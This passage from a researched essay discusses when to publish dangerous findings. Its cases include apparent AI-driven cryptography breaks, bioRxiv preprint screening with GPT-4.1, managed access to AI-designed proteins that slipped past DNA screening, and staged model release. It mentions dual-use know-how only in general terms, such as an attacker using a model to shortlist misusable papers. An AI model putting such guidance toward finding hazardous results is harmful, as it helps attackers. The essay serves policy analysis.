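Outsiders had begun guessing well before that. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. On the day of the NSA's announcement, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the agency had told operators to look for in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

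Others found the list less revealing. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance had specified larger alternatives, so the same choices would have appeared with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the agency had never said those algorithms were weaker and had not approved any of them for national security systems. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to worry about a much wider range of systems.

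But the guess soon gained support. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, also read the list as a sign of trouble with elliptic curves, and then heard from a source he considered reliable that one curve was broken. He added that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet read the messages. Neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed that the curve is broken.

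Defenders can also give a secret away through their repairs. According to int08h's blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), Google's Chrome team plans to stop trusting certain certificate keys based on the P-256 curve in March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward the replacement of their encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its most important systems is still the end of 2030. An observer who knew nothing about the mathematics could infer from these dates that the people who had seen the findings were in more of a hurry.

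These clues probably saved attackers less work than the imaginary shortlist of ten would. Mathematicians have studied elliptic curves for decades, and anyone using AI to attack current encryption would have tried them early. An attacker still has to find the method. But two companies working separately both found weaknesses, though not necessarily the same ones, so a third group might too. After The Information reported that OpenAI had told its staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography, Schneier thought the halt would help for only a few months, until openly available models caught up.

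### Why tell defenders anything?

The agencies could have kept quiet, and the curves would have attracted less attention. But replacing encryption takes years, and spies can record messages now and read them once they have a working attack. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses the problem as an inequality. If x is the number of years that information must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until an attacker can break it, the owner is in trouble when

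x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital needs to keep records secret for ten years, needs four years to change its systems, and will face a working attack in eight. Everything it sends during those four years will still be sensitive when the attacker can read it, so waiting until the attack is public would be far too late. If a warning leads the hospital to finish the change in one year, it exposes one year's records instead of four.

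Officials also couldn't have told all the defenders in confidence, because almost every organisation with a computer network depends on this encryption. According to Martin, Whitehouse hoped the news would stop people from arguing that the British deadlines were optional because powerful quantum computers might never arrive. He said post-quantum encryption already covered about 70% of the country's internet traffic, so the warning was mostly for those who had put off the change.

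### How often does suppression backfire?

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer who had posted an aerial picture of her house online in a collection documenting the California coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. Over the next month, more than 420,000 people visited the site. People now use the term "Streisand effect" for any attempt at suppression that increases interest in the thing suppressed.

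The picture had only four independent downloads before the lawsuit, which ended its obscurity almost at once. But people remember the case because it was so unusual.

Studies of book bans show that such cases can be misleading, because publicity about a ban can increase a book's sales but most bans get very little publicity. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) found that library loans of prominent banned books rose by about 12% compared with similar titles. *Book Bans in Political Context* (Goncalves and colleagues, 2024) looked at all 2,532 bans that the writers' organisation PEN America had recorded in American schools in one school year. Most of the books had attracted little interest beforehand, and national and state interest in them was largely unchanged afterwards.

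People also react more strongly to losing something they were using. In September 2014 the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that many users got software to evade the block, then used it to visit sites the government had blocked for years. They had done little about those older blocks before.

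In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for reaching blocked sites. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers also gave students temporary incentives to read foreign news, many kept reading it after the incentives ended. The students had access but needed a prompt, much as Zawahiri may have needed one to start reading about biological weapons.

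Quietly taking down an unread paper is therefore unlikely to cause a rush of interest. But these studies mostly measured ordinary readers, and a single new searcher wouldn't show up in library loans. Flerov was just one reader, and he noticed what was missing because he knew what should have been there.

Software can now detect some removals. European law lets people ask search engines to remove certain pages from the results for their names, although the pages stay online. Xue and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, showed how to identify such pages by searching for names taken from news articles and checking which articles were missing from the results. They found two removed pages that nobody had previously identified. A searcher with an archived copy of a research server could similarly compare it with the current version and read whatever had disappeared.

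### When is a warning worth the attention?

Obscure work is safest from attackers when nobody discusses it, but then defenders don't hear about it either. Which effect matters more depends on how likely attackers are to find the work anyway and how much a warning would help defenders.

Let q be the chance that attackers find and use a result if everyone keeps quiet, and r the higher chance if somebody issues a warning. Suppose the warning lets defenders prevent a fraction d of the harm. Warning people then reduces the expected harm if

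r(1 − d) < q, or d > 1 − q/r.

If a warning would raise the attackers' chance from 20% to 50%, it is worthwhile only if defenders can then prevent more than 60% of the harm. If it would raise the chance from 45% to 50%, preventing just over 10% is enough. A warning is therefore riskiest when the author has good reason to think that nobody will find the result. If skilled groups are already searching, silence protects little and the case for a warning is much stronger.

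A warning's wording also affects r. The NSA could be vague because a replacement for the old encryption already existed, and operators could follow the advice to install it without learning what was wrong with the old system. Many other warnings are useful only if they give the dangerous detail. For example, a forensic laboratory can't test for a new drug until someone tells it which molecule to look for, and a drug maker could use the same information.

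## What do publication rules ask about likely readers?

Funders, universities, journals and preprint servers have rules for research that someone could misuse. A rule could depend on what the result is, or on who would want it and how easily they could find it. Biology has the most developed rules, and nearly all of them depend on what the result is.

### American rules on dangerous biology

The US government funds a large share of the world's research on dangerous microbes, so its funding rules affect many laboratories. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) required extra review for projects that met three conditions. The project had to involve a listed agent or toxin. Experts had to see a real chance of one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Reviewers also had to judge that someone could use the findings to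 do serious harm with little or no modification. A stricter category covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

Most of the review took place before the work began. Researchers first assessed their own proposal. If the funding agency wanted to support it, a committee at their institution checked that assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits, and drafted a plan for doing and communicating the work. The experiments it covered could start only after the agency approved the plan. Researchers who realised partway through a project that it met the conditions had to stop and go back to the committee.

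None of the three conditions concerns readers. The committee could consider readers when it planned how to communicate the findings, and the US Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) has a separate part on the risks and benefits of doing so. But only projects that met the conditions on agents and outcomes reached that stage.

The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. It also called for a strategy on research without federal funding. Previous policies had not covered such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials had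 120 days to write the replacement but took more than fourteen months.

The resulting policy, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July and drops the list of agents. It bars federal agencies from funding research on any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and the consequences for society could be serious. If such an outcome is only possible, the project needs a review to establish that it doesn't fall under the ban.

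That review also comes early. Before applying for money, researchers must declare in writing whether their project might be covered. If it might be, they assess the risks and benefits with a committee at their institution. If an agency is considering the proposal, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A single national review body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. The institution's committee checks the project at least once a year, and researchers who find they are doing prohibited work must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered.

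Much of this was still being set up in late 2026. The national body was due by 18 October, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. Projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the new system is in place, under *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from NIH, the main American funder of medical research.

The new policy recognises that knowledge itself can be dangerous. Its definition of serious consequences includes an information hazard, and researchers must consider "informational" risks as well as biological ones. But it doesn't instruct anyone to work out who might look for the result. The closest provision lets intelligence and law-enforcement agencies share what they know with the national review body. Those agencies might know that a particular group wants a particular method, which a university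 committee could hardly find out.

Officials paid far more attention to who takes part in the research than to who might read it. Agencies aren't allowed to fund work in "countries of concern" or with institutions of concern abroad, although people there can read the paper once it is published. The distinction makes some sense, because a collaborator picks up tacit knowledge that a reader doesn't. But restricting who takes part does little to stop a group that already has the skills and lacks only the result.

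The policy has one short paragraph on publication, so the government exercises most of its control before the result exists. Authors must describe their precautions in a cover letter if the journal asks, journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) adds in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy is not intended to impede publishing.

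Reviewers would find it hard to take readership into account, since nobody can say at the proposal stage how many people will read the paper. Ignoring readership may even be the right policy for the most dangerous results. In terms of the earlier risk formula, reviewers in effect assume that somebody will search for the paper and find it, and ask only what that person could do with it, so a researcher can't win approval by predicting that few people will read the paper.

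The drawback is that reviewers examine only research that meets the conditions. Neither version would have covered Nichols's papers on MTA, Huffman's cannabis-like compounds or Ufimtsev's theory, because none involved a biological agent. Purely computational biology is also mostly outside the 2026 ban, even when it produces designs for new organisms. The Soviet officials who cleared Ufimtsev's book apparently made a similar mistake when they judged his result without considering how an aircraft designer could use it to evade radar.

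### What do journals catch?

In 2003 the editors of several leading journals, including Science and Nature, said they might sometimes have to reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefits, but they have seldom had to. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes many of the journals where such work would appear, received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. It specially screened the roughly 300 that dealt with listed dangerous agents and sent two of those for further review. Some years later, the ethicist David Resnik and his colleagues surveyed biomedical journals. Of the 155 that replied, about 8% had a written policy on dual-use research, and about 6% had reviewed any such research in the previous five years.

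Such low counts are hard to interpret. Perhaps few dangerous papers exist, or authors leave out the worst details before they submit, or editors don't recognise the danger. A later reform relied on authors instead. Between 2017 and 2019, a group of journals tested a reporting form with a box where authors disclosed any dual-use oversight of their work. The box took free text, so editors learned little about how anyone had assessed the risk.

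The best-known decision of recent years concerned horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus that is not known to be a serious danger to people. A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta built the virus from synthetic DNA as a step toward a better smallpox vaccine. Smallpox no longer exists outside two guarded laboratories, and the worry was that someone could remake it in a similar way. At least one leading journal rejected the paper. PLOS ONE referred it to a committee on dual-use research and published it in January 2018, after the committee agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

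The case for publishing relied heavily on what was already public. Other scientists had been building viruses from synthetic DNA since 2002, the virus's genetic sequence was in a database, and the team had mostly used known methods. An expert who wanted to repeat the work would supposedly learn little from the paper. Evans had also told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, and journalists had reported it in 2017.

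This argument assumes that readers could have obtained the information anyway, and its weakness is that this depends on the reader. A leading poxvirus laboratory could have put the published pieces together, but a less capable group might not have known which pieces it needed or that they would work for a virus of this kind. Andreas Nitsche, a virologist at Germany's Robert Koch Institute, objected that anyone who wanted to recreate a poxvirus could now find the instructions in one place. American judges had reasoned similarly about compiled criminal records.

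Critics also disputed the benefits. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, argued that they were small because there was little demand for another smallpox vaccine. Evans thought the demonstration was useful in itself, because people had doubted that anyone could do it and governments needed to face the fact that someone could. But the demonstration also removed that doubt for everyone else, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

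The people who defended publication did at least consider readers, since asking what is already public means asking what a searcher would have without the paper. But they seem to have imagined a searcher as capable as themselves, which is the mistake Shevlane and Dafoe warned against.

### Screening a preprint server

A journal's review does little good if the authors have already posted the paper on bioRxiv, as many biologists do. The server checks submissions for biosecurity risks, among other things, but the check is quick.

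In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much sensitive research gets through. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter, which looked for the names of dangerous agents and similar terms from official control lists, kept 2,361 of them (4.5%). The team then gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which scored each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The team flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

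The model flagged 232 of the 1,000. Of these, 114 met at least one of nine criteria for dual-use research, 142 met at least one of three concerning pandemic pathogens, and 53 met at least one of five concerning excessive practical detail. (Some papers appear in more than one group, and 13 appear in all three.)

The paper describes itself as a screening of about 52,000 preprints, but the model read only 1,000 of the 2,361 that the filter kept. If the model flagged the same share of the rest, the total flagged would be about 550, or 1% of everything posted, far above the microbiologists' two papers in 14,000. The first stages of the two exercises gave closer results, with about 2% of the journals' manuscripts and 4.5% of the preprints involving a listed agent or term. At the second stage, the journals took a further look at fewer than one in a hundred of those manuscripts, while the model flagged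 nearly one in four of the preprints it read. Most of that difference probably reflects the model's lower bar. A score of 3 can mean that the design of an experiment implies a concern the abstract never states, and Sharma and colleagues are careful not to call the flagged papers dangerous.

Their error checks are of mixed value. They scored 500 bioRxiv papers that the keywords had excluded and 500 random papers from arXiv, a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The average scores were 0.02 and 0.001, so the models did not rate every paper as dangerous. The team also showed that all the scores differed from random ones, but almost any model would pass that test because random scores would average 2.5.

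Other checks had worse results. A second model, gpt-oss, gave the filtered papers an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16, so the share flagged must depend a good deal on the choice of model. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, researchers usually want at least 0.8 before they rely on a measure and 0.67 before they draw tentative conclusions. Eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, and none reached 0.8. Criteria about practical detail, which matter most to somebody trying to use a paper, were the least consistent. No panel of experts checked the flags.

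Like the filters for training data, the keyword filter misses papers that don't use the expected words. Those papers are probably harder for attackers to find than the flagged ones, but reviewers won't see them either.

Whoever runs such a screen gets a shortlist of papers that might be worth misusing, both unread and famous. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the tool for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. An attacker could also run a similar screen. At the ten dollars per million tokens mentioned earlier, a model could process all 52,713 titles and abstracts, at perhaps 400 tokens each, for about $210. The list would be most useful to groups that want to do harm but have no particular result in mind, because obscurity would otherwise slow them down the most.

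How a server handles the output therefore matters as much as how accurate the output is. One of the paper's proposals is to have authors tick checkboxes declaring that their preprint raises dual-use concerns, so that others could filter for it. If only the server's staff could see the declaration, it could help them find the papers that raise concerns, but a public label would also help anyone else searching for those papers.

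### RAND's forms

Government policies and journals offer little guidance for a think-tank report on how AI might change biological weapons. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, writes such reports and devised its own disclosure procedure. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how the procedure works.

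While drafting a proposal, the project's leader fills in a first form, which usually takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known kind, or amplify an existing one. If the answer is no and the managers agree, the form ends there. If the answer is yes or maybe, the leader describes the information, who could exploit it, what harm it might do, and how severe that harm would be. The leader also proposes precautions, says how the team plans to share its findings, and lists the benefits that would be lost if the team dropped the project or kept the results private.

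The centre's managers then decide whether the project may go ahead. The team completes a second form of 16 questions within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than its midpoint. These cover how new and how accessible the information is, who might misuse it and how likely that is, and whether anyone could prevent, detect or trace the misuse. At the end, before publication, the team goes through both forms again to catch anything unexpected.

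The team scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, averages each set of scores, and adjusts the averages to fit a five-by-five grid. The square where the two averages meet gives the risk group. Low-risk work goes ahead without restrictions. At intermediate risk, the team publishes but leaves out hazardous material such as methods or sensitive data. High-risk results go only to selected people who need them, and the team should not do critical-risk work. In the paper's example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 put a study in the intermediate group.

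This is the only rule described here that requires authors to write down who might misuse their work. They must do this before they have become attached to publishing it, and reconsider the question once they know what they have found.

The scoring is too coarse for rare disasters, though. The likelihood scale comes from American intelligence analysts, who use seven ranges, and RAND merged the lowest two, so a score of 1 covers everything up to about 20%. The earlier estimate of a 1 in 2,500 chance that one of forty readers is dangerous would get the same score as a 1 in 6 chance that a weapons programme finds the report. Atanda and colleagues warn that lumping 0.01% together with 1% can hide large differences in expected harm, and they advise judging unlikely but catastrophic cases separately.

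The procedure also leaves every decision to the centre's own managers, who have an interest in what it publishes. For difficult cases, they can call in a review board that includes outside experts, but the board only advises. The paper concedes that self-regulation can fall short.

### AI research

AI researchers publish faster than biologists and with fewer checks. Most papers appear first on arXiv, where moderators mainly check that submissions are scholarly and in the right category. Conferences usually review papers at about the same time or later, so a conference that rejected a paper as too dangerous could rarely stop people from reading it.

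Since 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has required authors to complete a checklist stating whether they have discussed the work's possible harms and whether they have safeguards for releasing any data or models with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers can refer a troubling paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers. Under the conference's guidance, authors needn't speculate about applications of foundational work, but should point out any direct path to a harmful one. This disclosure is reasonable as a matter of honesty, but a searcher who finds an otherwise unread paper can also learn from it how the result could be misused.

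Computer security conferences focus on the people who can fix a vulnerability. USENIX Security, for example, expects authors who have found one to explain what they have done about it, such as telling the product's maker.

The large AI companies have published detailed frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, but these mostly don't cover papers. Some companies have sorted papers by topic. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, while it published much of its safety work. But topic was a poor guide to who would find its paper on induction heads useful. The paper counted as safety work, and the Stanford group used it to design a more efficient kind of language model.

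A few smaller organisations have gone further. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on AI alignment, made its research private by default, so its staff needed a reason to publish. In 2022 Conjecture, a London start-up, announced a policy that sorts projects into secret, private and public, according to who may know about them. Secrecy by default means researchers do not have to predict who will read their work, but it also keeps the work from outsiders who could have used it well.

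| Rule | What triggers it | Stage of review | Are likely searchers considered? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2024 | Listed agent, listed outcome and serious potential for misuse | Before funding and during the project | Not in the trigger; separate guidance on communication | Institution and funding agency |
| US policy, 2026 | Any biological agent, listed outcome and serious consequences | Before funding, then yearly | Not directly, though intelligence agencies may advise | Funding agency, advised by a national body |
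| Journals | An editor's or reviewer's concern | After submission | Sometimes, by asking what is already public | Editors |
| bioRxiv | A concern during a quick check | Before posting | No stated question | The server's screeners |
| RAND's procedure | A likely information hazard | Proposal, early stage and before publication | Yes, authors name who could exploit the work | The centre's managers |
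| NeurIPS | Every submission | At submission, often after posting online | Asks about harmful uses, not users | Conference organisers |

Asking authors to say who might search for their work will help only if they can answer. Nichols could hardly have named the entrepreneur who later searched the literature for new drugs, and a theorist who thinks of readers as colleagues may not think of a weapons programme. Intelligence agencies know more about who is looking for what, but the American policy gives them a way to share that knowledge only for federally funded work on biological agents. Authors in chemistry or AI have no comparable body to consult.

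## What can an author do besides publishing everything or nothing?

The options between posting a result openly and deleting it reduce different parts of the risk. That risk depends on whether a hostile group searches for the result, finds it, can use it, and would not have had it otherwise. Publishing where few people look reduces only the chance that the group finds the result, and not by much if the group is competent at searching.

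Lewis and colleagues offer three principles for biologists. Before starting, researchers should try to predict whether the work will produce dangerous information. They should consider how much that information would help people with good and bad intentions, and disclose it in the way that puts those with bad intentions at the greatest disadvantage. The right choice therefore depends on who might misuse it. If the only threat comes from a few sophisticated groups, authors can share an easy discovery widely, because those groups probably have it already. If the threat comes from many unsophisticated groups, even an easy discovery may be beyond most of them without help.

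They listed obscurity as one way to disclose findings. An author might, for example, avoid pointing out a misuse or write in jargon that only professionals follow. They also warned that this protection might not last as the literature became more accessible, and a chatbot can now explain the jargon to anyone.

### Not doing the work

An author can also choose not to do the research, which leaves nothing for others to find. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people argued about whether the paper should have been published. Another group at the same institution thought that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment.

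If an author doesn't publish, somebody less careful may do the same work. The Australian government leaned towards publication partly because another laboratory might have made a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting research on smallpox drugs, since it suggested that a vaccine might not be enough. There were stories at the time of scientists quietly throwing out their virus stocks after an alarming result, so that nobody else could learn from it.

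Governments can also stop research. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian relays a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down AI companies' research on cryptography by 6 December 2026. The agency also proposed rules for any work that continued, including security clearances and a first look at the findings. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that a ban won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI had pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do research, so a ban in one country may mostly silence the people who would have warned everyone else.

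### Leaving out the details

Withholding a method or dataset makes it less likely that someone who finds a paper can use it. In 2013 two papers described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. For that reason, the journal agreed to the authors' request to leave out the genetic sequence. But the omission also meant that fewer groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it, so there was no longer a reason to withhold the sequence. More openness would probably have shown this sooner.

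A case from 2026 shows how quickly someone can work out what a publication leaves out. Google researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies with fewer resources than previously thought. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) reports that the machine would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic components, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. Google published this estimate so that defenders could plan, but withheld the circuits, the instructions the machine would run. Instead it published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that one has a solution without revealing it.

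Gidney's team announced its quantum circuits without publishing them, and they stayed secret for two months. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that four months before the announcement, the team had published a multiplication technique for a different quantum algorithm. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, read the team's earlier papers, saw how the technique would apply, and posted circuits that needed about the same resources. Gidney, who had found the original improvement, wasn't surprised. He thinks that announcing a solution while withholding it draws more people to the problem, perhaps a hundred times as many in a field this small, and that they benefit from knowing an answer exists. He now favours publishing openly.

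Secrecy also made Google's claim harder to check. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's proof code to produce a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure, even though the company had no better circuits. Google fixed the code and its scientific claims survived, but readers who can't see the circuits have to trust the proof code.

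### Waiting for a defence

Delaying publication is useful if somebody spends the time building or installing a defence, so that the result no longer works when attackers get it. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is an early example of delay in AI. In February 2019 the company announced the model but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model that November.

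OpenAI had borrowed the idea of delaying release from computer security but, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, people's habit of trusting fluent text can't be patched like a software flaw. Two students copied the model before the delay ended, and when it ended OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers some months to study the model, but it's hard to name a defence that became ready between February and November. Anyone can now download far more capable models.

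The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 can be fixed, but the fix takes years to install. Soghoian argues that delaying publication is risky in this case because people panic when they know something is wrong but not what. Operators may rush a change that needs planning and testing, and take down important systems in the process. As he understands it, the cryptographers who could calm them are sworn to secrecy.

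Authors can also give defenders a head start by releasing the defensive part of their work first. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to learn how to detect it. For several months people had to email the team to get the largest version. But when the team used its detector to remove Grover's most obvious fakes, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector was retrained on many of them. A forger could do the same with any detector that is free to download, so Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to release one to everybody.

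### Checking who gets it

Managed access means releasing sensitive material only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. It directly reduces the chance that someone will find the dangerous part by searching, because the paper itself doesn't contain it.

In late 2023 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft found that AI-designed proteins could get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they spent ten months working privately on fixes with manufacturers and others, and went public only after the fixes were widely in use. Then they had to decide how much to publish. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Science rejected the first version of their paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

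The version that Science published in October 2025 is public, but its data and code are sorted into tiers by how hazardous they are. Scientists who want access to the restricted tiers apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, giving their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. The rules allow IBBIS to release the material once the risk subsides, and provide for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

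This avoids much of what went wrong with toxin H, because other experts can check the work and the restriction can end. But the fix still misses a small fraction of the redesigned sequences, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, so attackers can learn about a remaining weakness from the public part of the paper. A hostile specialist with a university post might pass the committee's checks, and few authors can pay for an endowment. The threat may also be small, since Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, said it had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years.

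Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers for AI software as well, and other researchers have proposed them for data on dangerous pathogens. The obvious drawback is delay in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers whether the pathogen-data proposal would have caused such a delay. Scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus openly in January 2020, and vaccine developers started designing within days. A committee that took a month to review each application would have delayed that work by a month.

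### Telling a few people

An author can also show the result privately to people they trust. This keeps it out of reach of search engines and AI agents, but any recipient might pass it on. If ten people each have a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he began to fear a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, say that this triggered Britain's bomb project. That probably gives him too much credit, because Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote the memorandum that persuaded British officials in 1940. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan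 Project, but he couldn't take back what he had told people.

Other physicists may have made the same discovery and kept the same silence. When several people hold a dangerous result and any of them can release it, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each holder, meaning well, has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If N holders judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

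1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ,

which is 16% for one holder, about 50% for four and 83% for ten.

Something like this happened with the hydrogen bomb. By the late 1970s, four governments were thought to know how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

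Researchers who know that others have the same finding can compare reasons with them before anyone publishes. Those who don't know of any others can set a higher bar for publishing by imagining that everyone else with the same result has decided against it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, a lone author should publish whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but one of four authors with the same finding should wait until the estimate is as large as the typical error in such estimates. The opposite problem arises when any member of a committee can block a paper, because the most cautious member then decides and too much useful work stays hidden.

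*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good, as Ignaz Semmelweis did when he urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear their advice would have improved history. The objection is weaker for dangerous findings, though, because publication is hard to undo. The essay makes some allowance for weapons technology, where it says people already understand the harm, but that doesn't help with an obscure result whose harmful use only a few people have noticed.

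### Should AI safety researchers publish?

AI alignment researchers have argued for years about whether to publish their work, mostly in interpretability. In 2023, two of them weighed the cases for and against, asked colleagues for their views, and concluded that no single rule would work. They advised authors to compare how much a result would improve AI safety with how much it would advance AI capabilities. They recommended sharing work with a lot of potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

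They thought that interpretability research had led to very few advances in capability so far. But they didn't find this very reassuring, because the tools might have been too weak to help anyone. They also expected a few publication decisions to account for most of the risk, so an author who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether a major one is safe.

One well-known theorist supports interpretability research but wants people to keep it private once it could make AI significantly more capable. The theorist guessed that the field hadn't reached that point and that closing it early would stunt its growth. As an alternative to publishing, the theorist proposed a network across organisations whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to build more powerful systems.

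Another researcher wanted colleagues to stop posting almost immediately. Far more people and money go into building powerful AI than into making it safe, so the researcher argued that nearly any insight about AI helps the builders more than it helps those working on safety. Calling an idea dangerous doesn't help, since builders can also learn from the label that the idea is powerful. The researcher admitted that there was nowhere suitable to share such work privately, and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves.

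Critics replied that few ideas actually improve AI, and that the valuable part is knowing which ones do. This reply, like the "nobody cares" model, underrates expert readers such as the Stanford group behind H3, which noticed a useful explanation and built on it.

The critics are more convincing about the harms of secrecy. People who can't read each other's work repeat it. Doctoral students need publications, so a closed field has trouble recruiting them, and funders struggle to judge research they aren't allowed to see. Mistakes last longer, as they did with toxin H. Secrecy can even make researchers worse at spotting danger, because those who are too frightened to learn what AI companies already know may mistake an old idea for a new and hazardous one. One experienced interpretability researcher thought that beginners worry far too much about the danger of their own work, since a first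 project without a mentor is unlikely to produce a real advance. The researcher also thought that choosing what to work on matters more than choosing what to publish, which is close to the first of Lewis and colleagues' principles.

Total silence seems hard to justify on this evidence, because it gives up all these benefits to prevent a harm that few papers are likely to cause. But the small number of harmful papers in the past is a poor guide to a future with better tools, so it would be worth setting up a private channel for the exceptions in advance.

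Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish interpretability research but say much less about how they build their strongest models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which used to keep its research private by default, now focuses mostly on public advocacy for halting the development of more powerful AI. The companies are more guarded about cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the American government about what to disclose and when. Babbush and Neven, who contributed to Google's paper, urge other teams to publish zero-knowledge proofs, but Gidney, another contributor, advises against it.

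### When caution gets in the way of thinking

A field that is careful for a long time can start to reason badly. A critic inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, argued that this has happened in the movement's biosecurity community because members are so afraid of information hazards. Senior people disagree about what is hazardous and can't easily explain their judgments without repeating the hazard. Junior people therefore defer to them without knowing their reasons, and many end up thinking about the same few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light.

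One of these ideas is to buy high-end respirators for 1% of the world's population. The critic put the cost at about $40 billion, or $500 each, for respirators that last around five years. A government would want to know which threat justifies the expense, which is what advocates feel least able to discuss. The critic also quoted someone who had spoken to a sympathetic professor, who couldn't understand how people expected to solve a problem without being able to talk about its nature.

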